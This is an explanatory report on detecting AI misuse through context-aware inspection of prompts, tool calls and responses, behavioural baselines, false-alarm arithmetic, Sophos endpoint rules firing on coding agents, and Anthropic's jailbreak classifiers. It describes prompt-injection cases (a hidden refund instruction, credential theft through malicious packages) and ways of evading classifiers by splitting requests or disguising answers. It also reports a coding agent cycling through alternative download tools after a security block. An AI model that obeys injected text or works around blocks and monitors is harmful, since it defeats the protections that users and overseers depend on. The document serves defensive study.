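# Context-aware inspection of prompts and responses, and behavioural baselines for AI agents

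## What is inspected, and how false alarms are counted

Context-aware inspection and behavioural baselines are two ways to catch misuse and misbehaviour of AI systems. Context-aware inspection judges a prompt, response or action together with the conversation, task or source it belongs to. A behavioural baseline is a description of normal activity, learned from past records, against which a detector compares new activity. Both supplement the older practice of endpoint-based judgement, which relies on the device, account, address, interface or command involved, without knowledge of the task. The eight cases below range from laboratory classifiers to company deployments. The usefulness of each detector depends heavily on how much harmless activity it flags.

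### An agent and its four inspection points

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe an AI agent as a large language model paired with tools, which are functions that gather information or cause side effects. A control program runs the agent in a loop. At each step, the program gives the model the task and the history so far, and the model produces either the next tool call or a signal that the task is finished.

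A trace is the record of an agent's work on a request, from the user's message to the agent's closing reply, including each tool call and its result. For example, suppose an employee of an online shop types, "Read the email from Dana Weiss, look up her order, and refund it if it arrived damaged." The agent calls the mail tool, which returns Weiss's email complaining of a broken lamp. It calls the order database, which returns order 4471, for one lamp at £60. It then calls the payment tool, which sends £60 to the card on file, and then it tells the employee that the refund has gone out.

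A detector can inspect that trace at four points. It can check the prompt for harmful requests. It can check the tool output (here the email and the order record), where outsiders can plant instructions. The tool call is the step that moves money or deletes files, so a check there can still prevent the damage. The response is what the user reads, and it may contain dangerous or confidential material. Microsoft lists the same four points in the documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, with the two tool-related ones still in preview. A Foundry operator who filters only user input and final output leaves everything in between unscanned. OpenAI offers developers checks in the same places. These four points are a simplification, since Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines eight, including the agent's start-up and the moment just before each call to the model.

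### Why the command does not settle the matter

In a second version of the story, the lamp arrived intact, and the employee types only "Summarise this morning's email." Weiss has added a line to her message, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system that reads it to refund order 4471. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI system reads in order to give it instructions that did not come from its user. If the agent complies, the payment tool receives exactly the same command as before, to refund £60 on order 4471, from the same server and service account.

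A rule that checks only the device, account, address, interface and command has the same inputs in both stories, so it must either allow the theft or block the proper refund. Tiffany and colleagues make the same argument about a tool for sending money. Using it is appropriate when the user wants to repay someone, but it is theft when the user wants a summary of the inbox.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives rough figures for this dilemma. The researchers gave an agent on a Linux computer 20 filing and email tasks. To test its security, they planted a message asking for emails about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee's address. With no restrictions, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks over five trials. A fixed rule against every action that changes anything necessarily reduced that to zero, because every task required changing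 something. A looser fixed rule, which forbade only deletion, allowed the agent to complete 12.2 tasks but did not stop inappropriate actions such as the forwarding. The researchers then had a language model write a separate policy for each task from the user's request and other trusted information. With these policies, the agent completed 12.0 tasks, and the forwarding was refused in every task except the one where the user had told the agent to do what urgent emails asked. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only 20 tasks, which the researchers devised themselves.

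Endpoint rules are still useful. For example, a £200 cap on any single refund limits the loss whatever the task was. But they cannot distinguish between identical commands issued in different contexts. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) generalises this point by treating security as a relation between an action and its context, including who authorised the action and for what purpose.

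A detector that compares an agent's actions only with its current objective can miss an attack that has changed that objective. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes an example in which an untrusted document triggers a file deletion. The deletion fits the agent's current objective because the document has already replaced the original one. A detector can catch this only by comparing the deletion with what the user asked for and with the source of the instruction.

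A detector that can see the steps of a task may still rely too heavily on the kind of tool in use. The paper on *StepGuard* (2026), a guard model that checks an agent step by step, includes a manual review of 307 false alarms. Of these, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. In another 25.7%, the agent had encountered something suspicious and handled it safely.

### Fit with the task, fit with the past

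Context-aware inspection compares an item with its surroundings. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a simple version for tool calls. A user asks for a summary of a networking event and its guests' email addresses. Before the agent reads anything, a language model uses the request and the catalogue of available tools to write a plan, which contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains an injected instruction to email an attacker. When the agent tries to send that email, ordinary program code finds no such step in the plan and blocks the call.

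A behavioural baseline needs no plan. If the shop's agent has sent 300 refunds a day for months, mostly under £100 and always after an order lookup, then a refund of £9,000, or one with no lookup before it, stands out. The idea is much older than language models. In *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection*, Stefan Axelsson (2000) described "anomaly detection" as treating everything unusual for a given computer or user as suspect. He wrote that it could catch novel attacks and abuses of legitimate privileges, which are hard to write into rules, but that an attacker could gradually teach such a system to accept the attacker's activities as normal.

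The simplest way to get past a baseline is with an attack that looks normal. Weiss's fraudulent £60 refund is one of 300 that day and is for an ordinary amount, so the figures don't distinguish it from a legitimate refund. The baseline also raises false alarms when harmless activity is new, such as the first refund in kroner on the day the shop starts selling to Norway.

Inspection misses a different case, in which a thief logs in as the employee and types "Refund order 4471". The refund fits the task because the thief wrote the task. Inspection also flags harmless steps that a task needs but the request does not suggest. In Shavit's tests, the plans covered every call in only 84.9% of harmless runs.

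Shavit compared the two techniques on logged runs of an older agent, built on a GPT-4o model from May 2024, which he strung together into sessions for twelve artificial users. He set each detector to flag 5% of harmless events. The plan-based audit caught 76% of injected calls inside otherwise normal sessions, while the behavioural baselines caught between 7% and 12%. When another person took over a session halfway, the audit caught 5%, no better than flagging at random, while a baseline fitted on the user's earlier sessions caught 24%. The artificial users differed only in their mix of tasks and their timing, so the 24% is at best a hint of how a baseline would do against real account thieves. The finding that each technique does better against a different kind of attack is more trustworthy, because it follows from what each technique compares.

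### Five measures and one example

Take a system that handles 1,000,000 events a day, 10 of them harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In round numbers, one day looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 989,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | 10,009 | 989,991 | 1,000,000 |

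The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.001%. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, 9 in 10. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses, 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 1%. The flag rate is the share of all items that it flags, also about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 9 in 10,009, or 0.09%. An analyst who opens these alarms in random order will go through about 1,100 of them for each real one.

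Two things in the table are easy to overlook. When harm is rare, the flag rate and the false-positive rate nearly coincide, because almost everything the detector sees is harmless. This is convenient for a company that cannot say which of its millions of events were harmful, since it can still count its flags. And precision does not belong to the detector alone. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*,

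precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

With *b* this small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. A perfect detection rate would raise precision only from 0.09% to 0.10%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would raise precision to 0.9%, and cutting it to 1 in 100,000 would raise precision to 47%.

Axelsson illustrates the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common a condition is when judging a test for it, with a medical example. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He then imagines a small computer installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-positive rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds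 of its alarms are real. At the same false-positive rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions still has 58% real alarms, so the detection rate matters much less than the false-positive rate.

Low precision matters because of how people respond to false alarms. Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties, but found no experiments on how such officers react to them. He relied instead on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar settings, which suggested that most people stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. Because this evidence comes from another field, the acceptable share of false alarms may be different for an AI system, but the arithmetic does not depend on that share. Axelsson found that several detectors of his day had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for his scenario. According to *Base-Rate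 Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), learned detectors had improved only slightly two decades later, and most still raised false alarms on the order of once in 100 harmless events.

Tests of agent detectors tend to understate the share of alerts that would be false when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items. They then tested detectors of their own on synthetic traces. One detector scored a randomly chosen attacked trace higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 88% of the time. It caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless traces. Half of the test traces were attacks, so its precision, the share of flagged traces that were attacks, was about 80%. If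 2% of sessions contain an attack, precision drops to 7.6%: out of 1,000 sessions the detector flags 203, and about 15 of those contain an attack.

### Repeated checks and the unit of counting

So far each event has faced one check, but a detector that examines every tool call in an agent's task can raise a false alarm on each one. Suppose a task takes 20 checks, each with a 1% false-positive rate. If the errors are independent, a harmless task passes all 20 with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.82. The other 18% of harmless tasks trigger at least one false alarm, and they stop if an alarm halts the agent. Reducing that share to 1% would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2,000 per check.

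An agent can realistically need twenty rounds of tool calls to complete a task. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 108 tasks, such as grading homework that arrives by email, across 32 applications. The strongest model tested needed 20.2 rounds on average. The paper's comparison with other benchmarks ranges from 1.7 to 26.8 rounds per task. A detector that checks every round with a 1% false-positive rate would raise at least one false alarm in about 2% of harmless tasks at 1.7 rounds and 24% at 26.8 rounds.

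Assuming that checks err independently is often wrong. With 20 checks, the share of tasks with a false alarm could range from 1%, if the checks always erred together, to 20%, if they never did. Shavit's strictest audit flagged 25.0% of harmless calls and 40.4% of harmless tasks. Most runs had three to five calls, and independent errors at the 25.0% rate would have affected 58% of tasks with just three calls. The errors evidently cluster, as expected when a plan omits a tool and the audit then flags every call to it. The audit blocked at least one call in 31.1% of harmless tasks. In the other harmless tasks it flagged, it only marked calls for review.

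The same calculation applies when a system checks a single action against many rules. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) scores each action against 23 prohibitions. It therefore reports both the false-positive rate pooled over all the individual verdicts and an "unnecessary interruption rate", the share of clean actions on which at least one prohibition fires. With a pooled rate of 1%, anywhere from 1% to 23% of clean actions could be interrupted.

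A published false-positive rate thus means little without its unit. Imagine that the shop's agent carries out 5,000 tasks a day, each with three prompts from an employee and 20 tool calls, nearly all harmless. Three suppliers each advertise a false-positive rate of 1%:

| 1% of what | False alarms a day | Harmless tasks affected, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,000 | 18% |
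| Queries (a prompt with its response) | 150 | 3% |
| Tasks | 50 | 1% |

Converting one row into another requires the number of calls and prompts per task and some idea of how errors cluster, which publications often leave out. Converting to or from a daily rate also requires the volume of traffic. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a pipeline that kept 61% of attacks at 5.8 false positives a day. A daily count is the most useful form for the person who has to read the alarms, but 5.8 a day is an error rate of 0.006% if there are 100,000 events a day and 0.6% if there are 1,000.

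Rates per task also come from small samples, since running a whole task takes a lot of resources. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) counts a task as a false positive if the defence causes even one unnecessary refusal, which is a strict and sensible definition. It reports a false positive rate of 0.0% for its own method on 50 harmless tasks, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. A competing method's 30% rate on database tasks came from three false positives in ten tasks.

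False-alarm rates in the same unit can still differ because the harmless items differ. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of plainly benign traces but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless traces that are difficult to tell from attacks, so its precision at a 2% attack rate could be from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the mix of the two. The difference was more drastic for a detector of poisoned memory, i.e. false entries that an attacker slips into the notes an agent keeps between sessions. Its first false-positive rate came from sessions in which the memory was poisoned but no data leaked. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports that in ordinary harmless use across 13 models, the detector flagged about 41% of sessions. Alarms rose with how often an agent looked something up in its memory and then sent a message,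 which is what many harmless tasks consist of.

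## Sophos: endpoint rules that fire on coding agents

Sophos, a British security company, sells software that monitors its customers' laptops and servers (endpoints) for attacks. In June 2026, this software was blocking commands on customers' machines from AI coding agents, which write and run code on a developer's own computer. Sophos had written the rules for malware and human intruders. It has published few numbers about how they apply to agents.

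### How a behavioural engine works

Traditional antivirus software compares files with known malware, so it can't detect intruders who don't use any. The Hacker News (2026) cites a finding by CrowdStrike, another security company, that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware because attackers were using valid credentials and trusted tools.

A behavioural engine therefore watches what programs do. On a Windows machine, it records each process (a running program), the parent process that launched it and the command line used. It also watches for sensitive operations, such as reading a browser's stored passwords or adding a program to the startup folder. It compares all this with a set of rules, one of which might match any script that decrypts browser passwords. The rules describe what attackers typically do, so the engine is not using a behavioural baseline, which would describe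 what a given machine or agent has done before.

Some rules block the action. Others are silent, meaning they record a match but let the action go ahead. Running rules silently is also a way to test them. Sophos ran an earlier engine update silently in a test programme before letting a small number of the rules block anything.

Sophos groups its rules by MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The catalogue divides attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's aims, such as obtaining passwords ("credential access"), running code ("execution") or surviving a reboot ("persistence"), and lists known techniques for achieving each aim. A match means that an action resembles one of these techniques, but doesn't show that an attacker was behind it.

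### One week of rule hits

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days in June 2026. The analysts counted the machines where rules fired on processes that AI agents had launched, directly or indirectly. Credential access made up 56.2% of the blocking hits and execution 28.8%.

The third-largest group, at 4.1%, came from Adaptive Attack Protection, a stricter mode that blocks usually harmless actions that attackers often abuse. Walsh writes in *Context-sensitive defenses in Sophos Endpoint* that the mode switches on when the software detects a human intruder at work on the device. The "context" here is the state of the device, not the task. Sophos explains elsewhere that administrators can also switch the mode on by hand or apply some of its rules permanently, so a hit from this group doesn't necessarily mean the software had detected an intruder. In every such hit the analysts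 examined, an agent had tried to run a program with a poor reputation score, and none of the programs appeared malicious.

The silent rules had a different mix of hits, with 38.5% for defence evasion and 34.0% for command and control, the traffic between an intruder and a compromised machine. Sophos attributes this to agents making network calls, launching other programs and writing commands in some of the same ways attackers do.

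Within credential access, a rule named Creds_3b produced 42.6% of the blocking hits. It relies on CookieGuard, which, according to HitmanPro's support site, terminates any attempt by another program, "malicious or not", to take a browser's passwords or cookies. A stolen login cookie can let a thief into an account without the password or the second authentication step. Sophos (2022) described intruders who spent months inside one network gathering cookies from Microsoft Edge.

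### Two examples, from request to alert

Sophos published the agents' commands but not the developers' requests, so the requests in these two examples are invented.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check a web page that requires a login. The developer has installed GStack, a popular pack of ready-made skills for agents, and Claude Code calls GStack's /browse skill, which connects the agent to a browser running in the background. To open the page as the developer, the skill needs login data that the browser stores encrypted. The Data Protection API, a service built into Windows, decrypts such data for programs running under the same user's account. The skill starts a chain of processes that ends in PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, which receives the encrypted data, has the API decrypt it and passes the result back up the chain. CookieGuard detects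 the decryption, and Creds_3b blocks it. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly benign but thinks the rule should still fire.

In the second example, the developer asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to run a project that needs a newer version of Python. At 06:47:35 Codex tries to download the installer from python.org using certutil, a Windows tool for managing certificates that can also download files. A rule named Lateral_1b blocks the command. One second later Codex tries again with a different output path, and the rule blocks that too. Ten minutes later it tries several more variations, then switches to bitsadmin, a Windows tool for background file transfers, which a second rule blocks. Attackers like both tools because they come with Windows and attract less suspicion than a program brought in from outside.

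Sophos treats the switch from one tool to the other as the most important detail. After a block, trying an alternative used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely. Sophos also states that Codex chose these tools "unprompted", which is plausible but can't be checked without the request. The developer might have told the agent to try again during the ten-minute gap.

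### Right by the rule, wrong for the task

Sophos interprets its telemetry as showing that the protections are "working exactly as designed". That is a fair description of Creds_3b, because CookieGuard is meant to keep every program except the browser away from the browser's credentials. The rule therefore works more like an access policy than a guess about intent. The policy also makes some sense for an honest agent, because once the agent holds decrypted login data, a prompt injection on the next web page could get it to send that data to a stranger.

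The description fits Exec_16a less well. Sophos wrote this rule more than five years ago to catch malicious PowerShell commands mildly disguised with a string-formatting trick. Agents now produce PowerShell with similar formatting, and Sophos has already modified the rule to reduce these false positives. The Codex block is somewhere in between. The rule correctly recognised a method that attackers use, but it stopped a developer who presumably just wanted Python from getting it.

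Whether a block was right for the task depends on facts that the published records mostly lack:

| Action | What the record contains | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's /browse skill decrypts browser data | The chain of parent processes and the command | The request, and where the decrypted data went |
| Codex tries to download Python | The agent's name, the tools and the python.org address | The request, though the address already makes harm unlikely |
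| Claude Code closes the browser, runs a script called decrypt_wp_pass.py on its data and lists saved Windows credentials | The parent process, the commands and a flag that switches off permission prompts | The request, and the contents of the script |
| Cursor, an AI code editor, writes a script to the startup folder | The parent process and a file name that mentions "EZConvert" | The request, and the contents of the script |

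The parent process is not enough to tell whether any of the four cases is an attack, because Claude Code is the parent whether it is following the developer or an instruction planted in a web page. Comparing the action with the user's request would help more, as with the two refunds in the previous section, unless an intruder typed the request. Claude Code's auto mode, covered in a later section, makes this comparison.

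An agent's name also doesn't prove its identity. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* mentions a repackaged claude.exe that was a malware loader. Checking the program's digital signature would catch many such impostors, but not a genuine agent that someone had hijacked.

The records Sophos published contain process trees and command lines but no conversations. This appears to be a general limitation of endpoint tools. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026) states that traditional endpoint controls cannot capture the prompt or the tool call, and CrowdStrike sells a product to fill that gap. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents* (2026) describes a rival product that records the user's request, the assistant, the server that supplied the tool and the resulting process together. Sophos also has an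 add-on, which Ellis says in *Introducing Sophos AI Defense* evaluates identity, permissions, data access and behaviour together. Ellis gives no detection or false-positive rate for it.

More endpoint data may not be enough to explain an agent's actions without the request it was given. Elastic, which also sells endpoint protection, reconstructed several days of activity on a developer's Mac in July 2026. Commands run under Claude Code had sent a username and password to a temporary public web address, opened a tunnel that exposed a program on the laptop to the internet, and installed background jobs to keep the tunnel running. This was consistent with a developer wanting remote access to a private dashboard, but also with something more serious, and Elastic's analysts did not decide between the two.

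### Why the figures give no false-positive rate

The percentages from June are shares of hits. Calculating a false-positive rate would require the number of harmless agent actions the engine checked and a judgement of whether each hit was harmful. Sophos provides neither, and it doesn't give the number of machines. The published shares would fit totals as small as 73 for the blocking rules and 47 for the credential rules, counting a machine once under each heading where it appears, but the real totals may be far larger. Counting machines also hides repetition, because a laptop where an agent triggers the same rule fifty times counts the same as one where it does so once.

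The closest thing to labelled data comes from Sophos's managed detection service, in which the company's analysts investigate customers' alerts. Between July 2025 and June 2026, they tagged 86 cases as involving AI. On review, Sophos classified 34 as genuine attacks and 25 as harmless developer tools that had set off behavioural detections. The other 27 only contained an AI-related keyword. These figures can't be used to estimate the precision of agent alerts, meaning the share that are real attacks, because nearly all the genuine attacks involved criminals passing off malware as AI software, and many alerts never become cases.

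Sophos has a commercial interest in presenting a block on harmless activity as the rule working as intended, but it calls its data a first pass and says the shift is "not large yet". The shift still matters because these rules used to fire almost exclusively on malicious activity. If a rule fires ten times a month across a company, nine of them on intruders, then ten additional harmless hits a month from agents would cut its precision from 90% to 45%.

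### The cost of exempting agents

Sophos proposes tuning some rules to recognise known, harmless agents and leaving other rules unchanged because the activity is risky whoever starts it. It says defenders have good reason to flag decrypting browser credentials, writing to startup folders and cycling through download tools. The Hacker News gives more specific advice, suggesting that companies narrow the noisy execution rules by the agent's parent process, its working folder or the reputation of the site it downloads from, while keeping the credential rules in force for agents. It also recommends disabling the Claude Code mode that skips permission prompts, if that mode is causing the noise.

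An exemption for a coding agent also covers anyone who can act through it. If a company exempts claude.exe and everything it launches, an intruder using the machine can ask Claude Code to export the saved passwords, and the exemption will cover the resulting commands. Another program named claude.exe may also be exempt. Exempting a working folder is no safer if other programs can write to it. In the startup-folder example, Cursor ran its PowerShell script from the user's temporary folder, so an exemption for that folder might have let the script through.

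Intruders have already used agents in ways that would benefit from such exemptions. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a campaign of at least 19 malicious software packages with names imitating legitimate developer tools. Once installed, they used prompt injection to make the victim's own AI assistant fetch login keys and cloud credentials and send them out. The assistant was genuine, so it would have passed a check of its name or signature. The report also describes an attacker who ran about a dozen agents through Cursor inside a customer's network. The agents wrote malware and tested it against security products, and the attacker later deployed ransomware. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ says he expects an outsider working through an agent to look much like an in-house agent pushing against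 its limits. He advises defenders to examine what happened before and after an attempted access.

Elastic gives AI tools extra scrutiny rather than an exemption. One of its rules (Elastic, 2026) raises a critical alert when at least two different detections trace back to the same AI tool. The rule recognises tools by process name, which is as easy to fake here as in an exemption, but malware that calls itself claude.exe would draw more scrutiny instead of being exempted. The rule also makes more work for analysts, since Elastic acknowledges that ordinary builds and package installations can set off the underlying detections.

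A narrow exemption is less risky. A company could let Codex download installers from python.org with certutil and continue to block all other uses of certutil. An intruder who took over Codex could then use the exemption only to download installers from python.org. But someone has to write and maintain an exemption for each harmless combination, and agents that try one tool after another will keep producing new combinations.

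For credentials, companies can avoid an exemption by using credential isolation, one of the controls Sophos recommends for agents. A separate program fetches the password or key, uses it on the agent's behalf and returns only the result. An agent set up this way has much less reason to decrypt the browser's data, so the company can keep blocking that action with less disruption to legitimate work. Sophos also recommends logging prompts as security records, which would give an analyst the request missing from all four examples.

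## Anthropic's exchange classifiers: reading the response with its prompt

Sophos had the agents' commands but not the conversations behind them. Anthropic serves its Claude models itself, so it has both the prompt and the response. Its classifiers read both to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They mainly target jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get a model to give help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a field. It is the most worrying kind because it could take a novice through a long process step by step.

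### Separate classifiers for prompt and response

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted topics. Their list for chemical weapons forbids help with producing the most dangerous chemicals and permits explaining high-school chemistry. They had a language model without the usual safety training write questions and answers on these topics. They then made more examples by translating and paraphrasing the originals and adding known jailbreaks.

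They trained two classifiers on the result. The input classifier reads the prompt and can block it before Claude answers. The output classifier reads only the response. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful. The system stops the response once that estimate passes a threshold.

An early prototype was hard to break but unusable. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none of their reports answered all ten forbidden questions in reasonable detail. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model. In automated tests, Claude refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers and 14% without them. The refusal rate on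 a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The 0.38% corresponds to about 19 extra refusals, an increase Anthropic described as not statistically significant. The classifiers behind that figure covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

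The weakness of this design is that neither classifier reads the whole exchange. An attacker can split a harmful request into parts that look harmless, or get the model to disguise its answer so that only someone with the prompt can understand it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers got past the older classifiers in both ways. These tricks usually make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one trick and 32.3% with another. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find other tricks that weaken the answers less.

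### Rereading the response as it grows

Anthropic's remedy is the exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt that led to it. It first assesses the prompt alone. As Claude writes, the classifier processes the new tokens in batches and assesses the response so far in light of the prompt. It stores its earlier computations, so it doesn't reprocess the whole text for every batch. Because the classifier has also read the prompt, it can detect a harmful answer that looks innocent by itself when the prompt contains the instructions for disguising it.

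The researchers found that their input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges, so they used it unchanged instead of training a new model. Classification took 50% more compute because a larger model now processed the responses too.

To compare the two designs, Anthropic paid outside testers to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

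That halves the rate, but the numbers are small. If both systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that the exchange classifier accounted for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities. Testers also reported that the four attacks that answered all eight questions on the older design took 27 hours on average, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The mechanism is still the best reason to expect an improvement, since a classifier that can't see the prompt lacks the information it needs to decode some disguised answers.

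### A cheap check before an expensive one

A cascade reduces compute by running a lightweight classifier on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what the first flags. Claude Code's auto mode and the trace-review systems at Google and Snowflake, all covered in later sections, also work in two stages.

Cunningham and colleagues built their first cascade from two exchange classifiers, one about a third the size and cost of the other. The small one escalated about 10% of traffic to the large one. For every 100 exchanges, the 100 small checks cost as much as 33 large ones, and the escalated exchanges add 10 large checks, so the total cost equals that of 43 large checks instead of 100. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that cost. Overall, classification became 5.4 times cheaper than with the single exchange classifier, though this includes a threefold saving from updating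 the larger classifier.

A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, so the researchers could set its threshold low. For example, if the first stage escalates 10% of harmless exchanges and the second flags 1% of those, the overall false-positive rate is 0.1%. The drawback is that the second stage can't catch harmful exchanges the first one missed, so detection rates multiply too. If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%.

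Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against this cascade, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. No attack drew answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The first stage can check the topic of the content instead of looking for attacks. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's cascade begins with a classifier that only decides whether the content is about biology.

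### A probe on the model's own activations

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which needs far less computation. For every token Claude reads or writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference in computation with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

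The probe also takes account of context. The activations for each token depend on all the text before it, including the prompt.

Write *ψ*(*t*) for the activations at token *t*. The probe's raw score and the matching probability of harm are

*z*(*t*) = *W* · *ψ*(*t*) + *c*

*p*(*t*) = σ(*z*(*t*)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*(*t*)))

*W* contains one learned weight for each activation, and *c* is a learned constant. The function σ converts the score into a probability of harm between 0 and 1, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of −3 means about 5%.

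Scores for single tokens are erratic, so the researchers average them over the last *M* tokens, with *M* = 16:

*s*(*t*) = [*z*(*t*) + *z*(*t* − 1) + … + *z*(*t* − *M* + 1)] / *M*

Suppose 15 tokens score −2 and one dangerous-sounding word scores 8. The word alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all 16 scores is about −1.4, which gives 20%. In live use, the system instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

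The training examples have a single label for the whole exchange, *y* = 1 for harmful and *y* = 0 for harmless, but the probe has to give a verdict while the response is still growing. Take two exchanges that begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. If every token counted equally in training, the conflicting labels would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout that paragraph. The researchers avoid this with a weighted loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

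loss = Σ *w*(*t*) × *ℓ*(*y*, σ(*s*(*t*)))

*w*(*t*) = e^(*s*(*t*)/*τ*) / Σ e^(*s*(*u*)/*τ*)

Here *ℓ* is the penalty at one token, which grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. The sum in the second formula runs over all the scored tokens *u* in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The setting *τ*, which was 1 in the tests, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. With *τ* = 1, a token with a smoothed score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. Rating the shared opening as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, even in the exchange that later turns harmful. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot to the loss, which is appropriate because a single alarm can interrupt the response.

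The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose attacks they had not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, a better result than the small classifier's and nearly as good as the large one's. The probe's scores also agreed less with the large classifier's scores than the small classifier's did. This makes the probe useful alongside the large classifier, because each can catch attacks that the other misses.

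In the production system, the probe monitors every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a blocking threshold of zero, the response would continue, because the classifier scored it as harmless more strongly than the probe scored it as harmful. With a classifier score of −2, the final score would be 0.2 and the response would stop. The probe's score therefore affects the final decision as well as the escalation.

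### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems on cost, robustness and refusals:

| System | Model guarded | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
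| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The compute column is relative to the older classifiers, so 3.5 means 3.5% of their compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% as much compute as the guarded model for Opus 4 traffic. The reduction in compute is the most reliable gain in the table because it follows from running far fewer operations.

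The gain in robustness is less certain. The final system's rate comes from a single vulnerability in 198,000 queries, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand, above the figure for the oldest design. The researchers also changed the test before running it on the cascade, replacing four of the eight questions and raising the maximum reward.

The older design has a refusal rate of 0.073% here, although Sharma and colleagues reported 0.38%. The figures come from two different pairs of classifiers, each with one for prompts and one for responses. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals when chemical-weapons classifiers guarded an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 0.073% comes from a later implementation that covered all four kinds of weapon and guarded Sonnet 3.7.

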